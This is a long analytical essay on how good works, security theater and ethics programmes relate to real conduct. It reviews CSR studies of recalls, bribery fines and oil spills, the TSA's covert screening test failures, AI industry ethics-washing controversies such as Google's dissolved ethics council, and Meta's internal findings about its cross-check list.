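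| Company's record before the recall | Recalls | Average change in value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does good and avoids harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97 |
| Neither does notable good nor notable harm | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63 |
| Does harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86 |
| Does both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97 |

Companies that did both good and harm lost the most. Minor and Morgan suggest that investors saw the good works as cover for the harm, which would mean these companies were punished more for having looked virtuous. The evidence for this hypocrisy penalty is thin, because results within the group varied so much that the gap between −2.51 and −0.90 percent could easily be chance. The gap between the companies with the cleanest records and those that only did harm is somewhat more reliable, at about twice its standard error.

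Even that gap doesn't necessarily mean that investors were forgiving. A company that avoids harm may have better managers, and if so, investors are right to expect a recall to cost it less.

*The Value of Corporate Citizenship* (Minor, 2015), a follow-up covering recalls up to 2012, separated responsible conduct related to products, such as careful quality control, from community work such as charity. Companies with the best product ratings lost 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points less of their value after a recall than those with the worst, a saving of about $1 billion for an average company in the sample. They also had fewer recalls. Companies with the best community ratings had more recalls than others and got no measurable protection.

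This is nearly the reverse of what Godfrey and colleagues found, perhaps because the events were different. After a recall, investors mostly want to know whether a company makes its products carefully, and they learn little about that from a donation to a local school. The outcome of a legal action may depend more on what officials think of the company's character.

### Lower fines for bribery

*Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examines how prosecutors treat companies in bribery cases. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, and companies settle almost every case by negotiating the penalty with prosecutors. A well-regarded company may get better terms because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait influences judgments of others. Prosecutors may feel the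 effect themselves, or may worry that a jury would. Companies seem to count on it. The paper cites research finding that companies facing jury trials direct advertising and good works to the places where their jurors are likely to live.

Hong and colleagues compared the penalties in 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 with the revenue each company had gained from its bribes. They report that a company scoring one point higher on a standardized KLD rating paid about 30 percent less, or $6.6 million.

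Better-rated companies might have paid less outrageous bribes, in ways the case records do not show. To account for this, the researchers used the length of each state's legal code relative to its population. Companies based in states with relatively long codes tend to have higher ratings, but the length of the code should have little to do with how a subsidiary in China bribes an official. When the researchers used only the differences in ratings linked to state law, the estimated reduction rose to 65 percent, or $14.3 million.

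Both percentages are somewhat too high because Hong and colleagues treated changes in logarithms as percentages. The exact reductions are about 26 and 48 percent. The second figure also depends on state law having no other connection with penalties. States with longer codes have higher earnings and pay their judges more. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the effect, but companies in those states might also hire better lawyers.

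Earlier versions of the research reported smaller reductions. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) put the reduction at $2 million, and a draft from March of that year put it at $2.5 million, almost half the median fine. Better-rated companies paid less in every version, but the size of the discount is uncertain.

### Two market crashes

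In 2017 the finance scholars Karl Lins, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo reported that goodwill had also helped companies during the financial crisis. From August 2008 to March 2009, American companies with high ratings for social responsibility had share returns four to seven percentage points higher than companies with low ratings. They argued that investors had lost trust in business generally and put more value on companies that seemed trustworthy.

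Researchers used the stock market crash of early 2020 to test whether a good record protects a company. One early study found that companies with high environmental and social ratings held up better. But Elizabeth Demers and colleagues found no protection once they adjusted for industry, finances and other company characteristics, and Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues found none among 1,750 American companies.

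The 2008 result and the later failures to replicate it could both be right, since investors had less reason to doubt companies' honesty during a pandemic than during a banking crisis. But neither crash provides much evidence about scandals, because most of the companies had done nothing wrong for investors to forgive.

### When a good name attracts attention

Newspapers may find a disaster more interesting when the company has a good record. Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee (2012), in *No News Is Good News*, found that oil spills were far more likely to make the news if the company had a very good environmental record, and that reporters were no gentler with greener companies. Spills at companies with very bad records also got more coverage than spills at companies in the middle.

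*CSR Offers No 'Halo Effect'*, a magazine summary, describes research on 20 of the largest US oil companies and several thousand spills from 2001 to 2007. The researchers suggest that people like news that surprises them or confirms what they already believe, and that a spill at a middling company does neither.

*The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999, similarly found that a good reputation can be a disadvantage because a defect violates higher expectations. But this was a reputation for well-made cars, not for good works, so drivers may have felt let down without thinking the company hypocritical.

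More coverage does not necessarily mean a heavier punishment. Evidence from gas stations suggests that BP's "Beyond Petroleum" advertising helped the company after its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, although the magazine summary guessed that it probably had not. Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising as Insurance or Commitment?*, found that prices at BP stations fell by 4.2 cents a gallon compared with stations in areas without BP, about a quarter of the usual profit margin. Prices fell less where BP had advertised more before the spill. BP also lost about 5 percent of its share of stations in places where it had advertised little, and no significant share elsewhere.

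BP might have advertised most where people already liked it. Barrage and colleagues accounted for this with differences in the local price of television advertising, which affect how much a company advertises but probably not what people think of it. They could not fully separate the effect of BP's green image from that of familiarity with the brand, although the environmental advertisements seemed to protect BP more in places with greener customers.

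BP had not earned this protection by being careful. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, so drivers who blamed the spill on bad luck because of the advertisements were wrong.

The protection may also run out. HEC Paris, a business school, cites a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang in which the protection quickly disappeared after a company's next negative event.

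### Companies that give more and spill more

*Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) reports that oil companies that donated more had more spills afterwards. Their donations still cushioned the share price when a spill happened. For every $100,000 a company gave, additional spills the next year caused between $160,000 and $1.9 million in damage, according to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*.

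The link between donations and spills appeared only for spills that companies could control, and only in states where they faced weak scrutiny. Company size alone probably does not explain this pattern. Big companies may both give more and spill more, but size would probably produce more spills of every kind. *Using philanthropy as insurance*, from the ESSEC Philanthropy Chair, points out that the study does not prove that donations cause spills. The study also covers only one industry.

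One possible explanation for the pattern is adverse selection, in which companies that expect to do harm do more good works to protect themselves, as Godfrey's formula implies they should. Another is moral hazard, in which managers take less care because they know their company's reputation will protect it.

A third possibility is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. This can happen without any calculation about punishment. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had first been given the chance to reject openly sexist statements were more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. A 2015 review of 91 studies found a small to moderate effect on average, but a later reanalysis concluded that journals' preference for positive results had inflated this estimate and that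 the true effect might be close to zero.

The evidence from companies is limited. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong found in 2013 that good works at 49 large American companies tended to precede irresponsible conduct, especially when the chief executive cared about appearing moral. In a field experiment, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired workers online and told some that the employer gave to charity on their behalf. Those workers were more likely to cheat the employer than the others.

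Good works can also follow misconduct. Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon examined nearly 3,000 companies over 15 years and found that many do more good when they are doing more harm, according to Reason's *Bad Company*. That looks like making amends or repairing an image rather than licensing. In the oil study the donations came first, which fits licensing, but weak scrutiny should matter less to someone who feels entitled to a lapse, so calculation seems a slightly better explanation.

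### Telling sincere programmes from cosmetic ones

An insurer would inspect an oil company's pipelines and charge more if they leaked, but nobody does this for the reputational insurance a company gets from good works. The public gives credit for what it can see, and a careless company can give as much to the same charity as a careful one. In Godfrey's theory, people must believe a gift is genuine for it to protect the company, but they can be mistaken.

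Minor suggests that some companies give insincerely, and that if an investigation after an accident exposes them, they lose more than if they had given nothing. This could explain why companies with middling community ratings did worse after recalls than those with low ones. But he added the idea after seeing that result, so the result doesn't independently test it. Evidence from the oil industry also casts doubt on the idea. According to ESSEC's summary, donations protected companies *more* when negligence had caused the accident.

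A programme is a better sign of sincerity if it deals with the danger that the company itself creates. A toaster maker's quality control makes its toasters safer in a way that its charity does not, and companies that did well on quality control had fewer recalls. Such work is also harder to fake. Minor and Morgan give the example of a manager who turns down the cheapest supplier because it treats its workers badly. The manager has to investigate suppliers, pay more and keep checking. The extra cost isn't listed separately in the accounts or reported in newspapers, so the strongest evidence of good character may earn a company little goodwill before a scandal.

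A company's accident record is easier to check than its motives. Luo, Kaul and Seo could compare donations with spills because American law requires oil companies to report spills and corporate foundations to report gifts. The comparison would be impossible in an industry that doesn't have to report its accidents, or whose worst accidents are so rare that a careless company can go decades without one.

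## Security theater and airport screening

Terrorist attacks on airliners are too rare to show how well airport checkpoints work, so the US government has tested its checkpoints by sending people through them with hidden weapons and fake bombs. These tests provide unusually direct evidence of whether a reassuring safety measure works, although most of the details are secret.

### Feeling secure and being secure

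Bruce Schneier introduced the term "security theater" in 2003, the year he published his book *Beyond Fear*. He told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that he invented it specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001 to screen American air passengers.

Schneier thinks of security as both a reality and a feeling. The reality depends on how likely each danger is and how much each countermeasure reduces it. The feeling depends on psychology, so people can feel more or less safe than they are.

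Schneier at first wrote about security theater mostly as a waste, but in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) he made an exception for cases where people are more afraid than they need to be. He had visited friends in a maternity ward where every newborn wore an ankle bracelet that set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby through the doors. Kidnappers had taken about 233 American infants in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thought the bracelets mainly calmed parents while staff took their babies away for tests, and that this was worth the small cost. He also defended the use of National Guard troops with unloaded guns in airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

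This kind of reassurance can backfire. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) reports that an audience member at a 2008 talk by Schneier pointed out that people will go on feeling safe if the danger later grows. By the following year, Schneier had again become less favorable to security theater. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) argued that leaders should calm people by visibly refusing to panic.

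His definition also changed. In 2007 he defined security theater as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", and in 2009 as a measure that makes people feel more secure without making them more secure. The bracelet is theater only in the 2007 sense, because it might well stop a kidnapper, even though kidnappers are very rare. The 2009 definition is easier to apply because it does not depend on anyone's intentions.

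### How theater arises without liars

Frightened people want their leaders to act, and the obvious response is to block whatever the last attacker tried. American passengers had to take off their shoes because Richard Reid had boarded a plane with explosives in his. The limits on liquids followed a 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. But attackers can switch methods. In *Airport Passenger Screening*, Schneier joked in 2006 that travelers should be glad Reid had not been the "underwear bomber", and on Christmas Day 2009 a man on a flight to Detroit tried to set off a bomb in his underwear.

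Schneier considers intelligence, investigation and emergency response the most effective defenses, but voters rarely see them. British police caught the liquid bombers through investigation, and he thinks they would have done so whatever the target or the explosive.

Officials also have more to fear from dropping a measure than from keeping a useless one. In 2018 CNN reported that a TSA working group had studied ending screening at airports that serve only small planes. The group estimated that this would save $115 million a year, with a "small (nonzero)" increase in risk. The TSA had not proposed the change, but Senator Charles Schumer wrote that it would clear the runway for terrorists. Schneier (*Entries Tagged "security theater"*) predicted that politics would kill the idea regardless of its merits.

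In a 2025 paper, Schneier and John Kelsey argued that such choices are rational for the people who make them. An organization may need to convince a regulator or a jury that it did everything it could, even if it could do very little. A hospital that rejected the bracelets might lose in court to a weeping mother even if the statistics supported its decision. The businesses Meyer and Rowan described put up No Smoking signs for much the same reason.

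### What the covert tests found

The test results that have reached the public look terrible for the checkpoints.

| Tests | Reported result | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 to February 2002 | Screeners missed 70% of knives, 60% of fake bombs and 30% of guns | Schneier's 2006 essay |
| Shortly before March 2006 | Testers got bomb-making parts through in 21 of 21 attempts | Schneier's 2006 essay |
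| Reported in 2007 | Screeners failed 75% of the time | Leak to USA Today |
| Reported in 2015 | Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests | Officials briefed on a classified report |
| Reported in 2017 | Screeners, equipment or procedures failed around 80% of the time | One unnamed source |

These figures do not establish a trend, because the testers hid different things and the government has kept most of their methods secret. The 2017 figure is especially imprecise. When a reporter asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark," according to *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The source also said the result was better than in 2015.

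*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that airport checkpoints failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. Seventy tests is a small sample, but if they were typical, the checkpoints were probably catching no more than about 12 percent of such attempts.

In 2013 the TSA's head, John Pistole, responded to earlier failures by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That defense does not work well for the 2015 tests. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, ran them independently of the agency. In written testimony, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), he said that the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Their results were consistent across eight airports of different sizes. Roth could not confirm the leaked figure in public,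 but he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said that his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". The auditors did have one advantage over real attackers, since they had little to fear from being caught and so had less reason to look nervous.

Peter Neffenger, who had taken over the TSA that summer, told Congress that the tests had covered only the body scanners and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth replied that his auditors had tested the whole checkpoint, including its staff and procedures. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *TSA* (2017) contains the full exchange. Roth seems to be right about what the tests covered, but he also wrote that they accurately reflected "the totality of aviation security", which goes too far because checkpoint tests don't cover defenses such as locked cockpit doors.

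Neffenger blamed the agency's years of pressure on screeners to keep lines short, which led them to clear passengers without fully working out what had set off an alarm. He also blamed its expectation that each screener memorize 3,100 separate tasks. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (2016), Rebecca Roering, a TSA manager in Minneapolis, said managers had to report, analyze and correct any excessive waiting time immediately. But the monthly tests of whether officers could find weapons and explosives, she said, did not count toward any performance measure.

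Jennifer Grover of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the senators that the TSA had also tested its body scanners in the laboratory without checking how well screeners used them in airports. The machine tests of cigarettes had a similar flaw, because they did not account for how people smoked.

### The end of the shoe rule

In March 2020 the TSA let passengers carry 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitizer, more than three times the usual limit for liquids. Schneier took this as an admission that the limit had always been theater. But the agency had warned that staff might have to screen the bottles separately, so the exception is weaker evidence than he suggests.

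In July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the 2006 rule that passengers must take off their shoes. She credited new technology and "multi layers of screening", according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). AARP reports that one of these layers was a stricter requirement for identity documents. The TSA's announcement, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more hospitality and shorter waits.

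According to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, the department's inspector general raised doubts with Noem's office in August 2025 and in November completed a classified report, which found that many body scanners could not effectively detect threats hidden in shoes. The report drew on new covert tests, but no failure rate seems to have leaked this time.

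The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it. They did not include the head of the TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the report's recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. The following month Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA reverse its shoes-on policy, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the change had never put travelers at risk, according to Stepheny Price's *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Fox News, 2026).

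If the inspector general is right, the old rule that passengers remove their shoes was not pure theater, because it let screeners check something that many scanners miss. It may still not have been worth the trouble, since an attacker could hide the same explosive somewhere else. Keeping a checkpoint's weakness secret can be reasonable, because publicity could help attackers, but it is hard to see how keeping the finding from the TSA's leaders protected anyone.

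### How a leaky checkpoint can still deter

Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, disagrees that airport screening is theater. He told Rahmanan that even crude screening discourages attackers. The United States began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening probably helped, but the United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Cuba.

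A low detection rate could deter an attacker who would lose much more by being caught than they would gain by succeeding. Suppose an attacker values success at 10 points, would lose *C* points if caught, and gets nothing by staying at home. If the chance of detection is *d*, the attack is worth trying only when (1 − *d*) × 10 is greater than *d* × *C*, so the attacker gives up once *d* is above 10 ÷ (10 + *C*).

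| Invented example: points lost if caught | Detection rate above which the attacker gives up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 190 | 5% |

A checkpoint that catches 20 percent of attempts deters anyone for whom capture is more than four times as bad as success is good. This might include an organized group if one arrest would expose its other members. At 5 percent, close to the leaked result for 2015, capture would have to be more than 19 times as bad. Low detection rates work better against plots that need several people. If five attackers must all get through, and screeners catch each one independently, the plot has a 33 percent chance of getting past screening at a 20 percent detection rate and a 77 percent chance at 5 percent.

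The attacker's decision depends on the detection rate he expects, not the true one, so an impressive but useless checkpoint could still deter people, at least until someone leaked its test results. As Schneier pointed out in 2006, deterring an attacker at the airport may also just send him to a shopping mall, though Schneier accepted that planes deserve some extra protection because even a small bomb can kill everyone aboard.

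Schneier and Price disagree less than their language suggests. In the same essay, Schneier wrote that basic screening was probably good enough, because it stops amateurs and copycats and makes professionals uncertain. He objects mainly to the extra procedures and would rather spend the money on intelligence. But as Roth testified, 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence agencies, so there is "no easy substitute for the checkpoint".

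### Security that works but costs too much

A measure can also provide real security and still be a poor use of money. In 2017 Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared the cost of airport security measures with the lives they might save. According to Schneier, they concluded that most of what the government does either fails to prevent terrorism or costs too much for the protection it gives.

The TSA cost about $8 billion a year at the time. If, for illustration, a successful attack did $10 billion of damage, the agency would break even only if it prevented about four attacks every five years that other defenses would have missed. Screening at small airports cost $115 million a year, so it would break even by preventing one attack about every nine years, even if each attack did only $1 billion of damage.

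Price objects that nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevents. That is true, but it makes the spending as hard to justify as it is to criticize. Someone who believes in deterrence still has to explain why it requires $8 billion rather than half as much.

### Telling theater from security

A security measure can be visible without being theater. Passengers can see reinforced cockpit doors, and Schneier considers these doors and passengers' readiness to fight back the two most important improvements since 2001. Less visible measures can be useless. From 2007 to 2012, the TSA spent about $878 million on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception. The Government Accountability Office reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people at all.

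A better way to identify theater is a realistic adversarial test, in which someone tries to beat the measure under ordinary working conditions, using methods a likely attacker would have. Critics ask whether AI companies' safety tests meet this standard. The acceptable number of failures depends on how much harm each one could do. One missed bomb can destroy a plane. By contrast, Schneier defended paper vaccine cards in 2022, even though anyone could forge them, because a few cheats would not undo the benefit of everyone else's compliance.

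By this standard, the checkpoints of 2015 were close to theater against anyone who deliberately hid a weapon, since untrained auditors reportedly got past them almost every time. They may have worked better against careless or impulsive people, whom the auditors were not imitating. The TSA points to the thousands of prohibited items it finds each year, including a knife inside a toothpaste tube, but it doesn't know how many of their owners meant harm.

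## Ethics-washing in the AI industry

In the late 2010s, large technology companies published principles for ethical AI, appointed ethics boards and paid for university research on AI's effects on society. They had reason to worry about their reputations. Facebook faced public anger because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on millions of its users, and Google's employees were protesting against its work for the US military. By 2018 some academics were calling the new programs ethics-washing. An early essay, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018), credits the word to a talk that the internet law scholar Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May.

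### Ethics in place of law

Wagner argued that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". Governments agreed that they had to act on new technology but not on how, and ethics was easier than passing laws. He recalled a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

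Wagner similarly criticized the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He wondered why the Commission did not simply enforce the Charter, which is already law and, unlike guidelines, can be invoked in court.

He saw some use for ethics, but wanted any ethical programme to meet minimum conditions, such as independent oversight, regular involvement of outsiders, and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law.

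The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the group of 52 experts who wrote the Commission's guidelines. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 members in the group from companies and their lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for proposing "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines". Neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, which instead advise readers to weigh "tensions" between principles.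 Ursula Pachl, of a consumer organization, mainly blamed the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

This account is plausible, although it comes from people who lost the argument. The group aimed for consensus, so members from industry could probably block a red line without persuading anyone else. Academics could do the same. Two of them, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the group removed a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. The section was reduced to a footnote.

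Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world, but he objected that they were not binding. The group had also suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. That delay suited companies that opposed regulation, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Machinewashing

The business ethics scholars Peter Seele and Mario Schultz later developed the comparison with greenwashing into a detailed model of what they call "machinewashing". Its causes are much the same as in Delmas and Burbano's account of greenwashing, and uncertain regulation is the most important. In the model, companies want a better reputation, an advantage over competitors, and continued control over data and algorithms. They may mislead people with words, images, omissions, symbolic measures such as ethics boards, or hidden lobbying. If this works, they win public acceptance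 and delay new laws.

Seele and Schultz also describe how AI differs from older industries. An oil spill is easy to see, but a biased algorithm may harm people who never learn that a computer made the decision. Software also changes after it goes on sale, so an update can make a true claim false.

Seele and Schultz's model of machinewashing is meant to guide research and does not measure how common the practice is. They define machinewashing as a strategy, which makes it hard to prove from outside a company. An outsider would struggle to tell, for example, whether Google's short-lived ethics council was part of a strategy or just a mistake.

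### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) said the council would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. The members were unpaid and Google did not have to follow their advice.

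Google's ethics council included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on gay and transgender people and on immigrants, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The person who took credit for choosing her had defended the choice as "diversity of thought", according to the employees' letter, quoted in Boing Boing (2019). Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat, writing that he didn't believe it was "the right forum", Fortune (2019) reported.

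Google ended the council on April 4, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Joanna Bryson, who had stayed on the council, was disappointed that Google could not explain why it had chosen the board, according to The Register (2019).

Google dissolved its AI ethics council before it had given any advice, which makes it a less clear example of ethics-washing than critics often suggest. The protest against the council was also about its members rather than its limited power. Its design is a better reason for suspicion, since eight volunteers meeting four times a year could hardly have kept up with Google's work on AI. Google would answer that the council was meant to supplement its internal reviews.

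### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also had an Ethical AI research team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her after she resisted efforts to quash her research (Williams, 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*).

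Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and that reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had told colleagues that their work on diversity was making no difference. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. News reports said she had been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru.

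Google may have been right about the late submission and the missing research. Many employers check papers before publication, and a company can have good reason to dismiss someone who copies private data. But according to Williams, documents leaked in December 2020 showed Google encouraging its researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology, which makes it harder to believe that the reviewers cared only about quality. Whatever their motives, Google's managers could stop its ethics researchers from publishing criticism of a technology the company was developing. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, so the criticism still reached the public.

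### Who pays for research on AI ethics

University researchers don't need a company's permission to publish, but many take company money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's, including its Council for Tobacco Research. They examined the computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received grants or awards from a large technology company. The share for all computer science faculty was 52 percent (77 of 149). When they also counted past jobs and student funding, the shares rose to 97 and 84 percent.

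These figures do not show that companies favor ethics researchers in particular. Among faculty working on any kind of AI, 48 of 83 had received direct funding, the same 58 percent as among ethics researchers. The brothers left out 16 ethics researchers whose funding they could not determine. If none of those had received any, the share for ethics researchers would fall to 39 percent.

Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can change research without anyone intending it, because scholars adapt their questions to what funders like. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence universities, and critics of these companies have no collection of internal documents like the one that revealed the tobacco industry's motives. The brothers may be right about this effect of funding, but counting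 grants cannot establish it. Someone would have to compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers, as others have done for secondhand smoke.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and its harms are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking. Scholars also often need a company's cooperation to study its systems. The brothers chose tobacco partly to provoke, after finding that colleagues trusted peer review to prevent bias. One of them, Mohamed Abdalla, had interned at Google, which would count as a financial tie by their own measure, though it evidently did not stop him from criticizing the company.

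Critics also fault the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others founded in 2016 to develop good practices. The human rights organization Access Now left it in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing such companies' behavior takes time.

### A budget but no veto

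For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms use ethics in considerably different ways. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell a serious ethics office from a symbolic one.

In 2025, Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade defined ethics-washing as signaling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it, whatever the company's intentions. In their view, an ethics office is merely symbolic if it has no power inside the company. To have power, it must deal with uncertainties that matter to the company, be hard to replace, and be central to other departments' work.

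They suggest looking for signs such as specific requirements for product teams, projects that need the office's approval, and a record of refusals that other departments respected. They would also check the office's budget, its staff's qualifications, and whether employees can criticize the company freely. If a company advertises its ethics but won't answer such questions, they count that as evidence of ethics-washing, though not proof.

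Suppose an AI company gives its ethics office $20 million a year and 50 staff to review every product before launch, but lets product managers ignore its advice. The budget allows thorough reviews, but the office's influence depends on how often managers follow that advice. If the office recommended changes to 40 products last year and managers changed 30 of them, it has real influence even without a veto, perhaps because the chief executive supports it. If they changed two, the office is close to symbolic.

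Even a count of 30 accepted recommendations out of 40 could mislead, because managers might have accepted the easy changes and rejected the ten that would have delayed a launch. Biddle and his colleagues call an ethics office like this "selectively committed" and accept that a company can use one for ethics-washing. To tell whether a company is doing this, an outsider would need to see each recommendation and what the company did with it.

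One part of their test seems wrong for ethics offices. They consider an office central if closing it would quickly and substantially hold up the company's main work. But closing an ethics office that often delays risky products would speed that work up.

### Ethics bashing and us-washing

Some critics of ethics-washing have come to distrust ethics itself. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objects to treating moral philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, a rival to political action, or ivory-tower talk. She sees moral philosophy as a way to examine policies, which could include asking whether companies should regulate themselves at all. Her criticism doesn't apply to Metzinger, who wanted universities to do more work on AI ethics.

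Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, replies that philosophers have made ethics easy to misuse by writing so many lists of principles. A company can adopt a general principle without changing anything. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behavior. He would rather ethicists studied particular cases closely.

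In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt warns against "us-washing", his term for blaming AI in order to feel innocent ourselves. He recalls a note on a railway station's cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change. People had turned friendliness into a sales technique long before chatbots imitated sympathy, and he thinks that blaming only greedy companies would excuse the customers who wanted that friendliness. This is a fair point about chatbots that people choose to use, but it applies less well to the patients whose records went to DeepMind, because they had no say in the transfer.

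### What lasted and what became law

Companies closed several of their ethics teams within a few years. Twitter cut its AI ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company.

The Commission's guidelines eventually led to law. In February 2020, the Commission published its first plans for regulating AI. Two ethicists from the expert group then complained that it had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mentions the guidelines in its preamble and covers most of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out.

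| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Companies must let people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act excludes military uses |

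The bans took effect on February 2, 2025. Two days later, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

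## What social media companies said and what their own research found

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was called Facebook until October 2021. For years it employed researchers to study how its products affected people. Much of what they found became public through Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's civic integrity team ("integrity" is the company's word for work against abuse and harmful content). Haugen copied thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021, and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, financial regulators and Congress. The documents offer a rare chance to compare what executives said in public with what their staff wrote about the same subject.

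### Equal rules and the cross-check list

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had said publicly that Facebook's rules applied to everyone. But under a program called cross-check, the company set aside rule-breaking posts by celebrities, politicians and other listed users for further review instead of deleting them immediately. Many of those posts were never reviewed further. In a 2019 review, staff wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." By 2020 the list included at least 5.8 million users. In one case, a soccer star's post containing nude photographs of a woman reached 56 million people before the company took it down.

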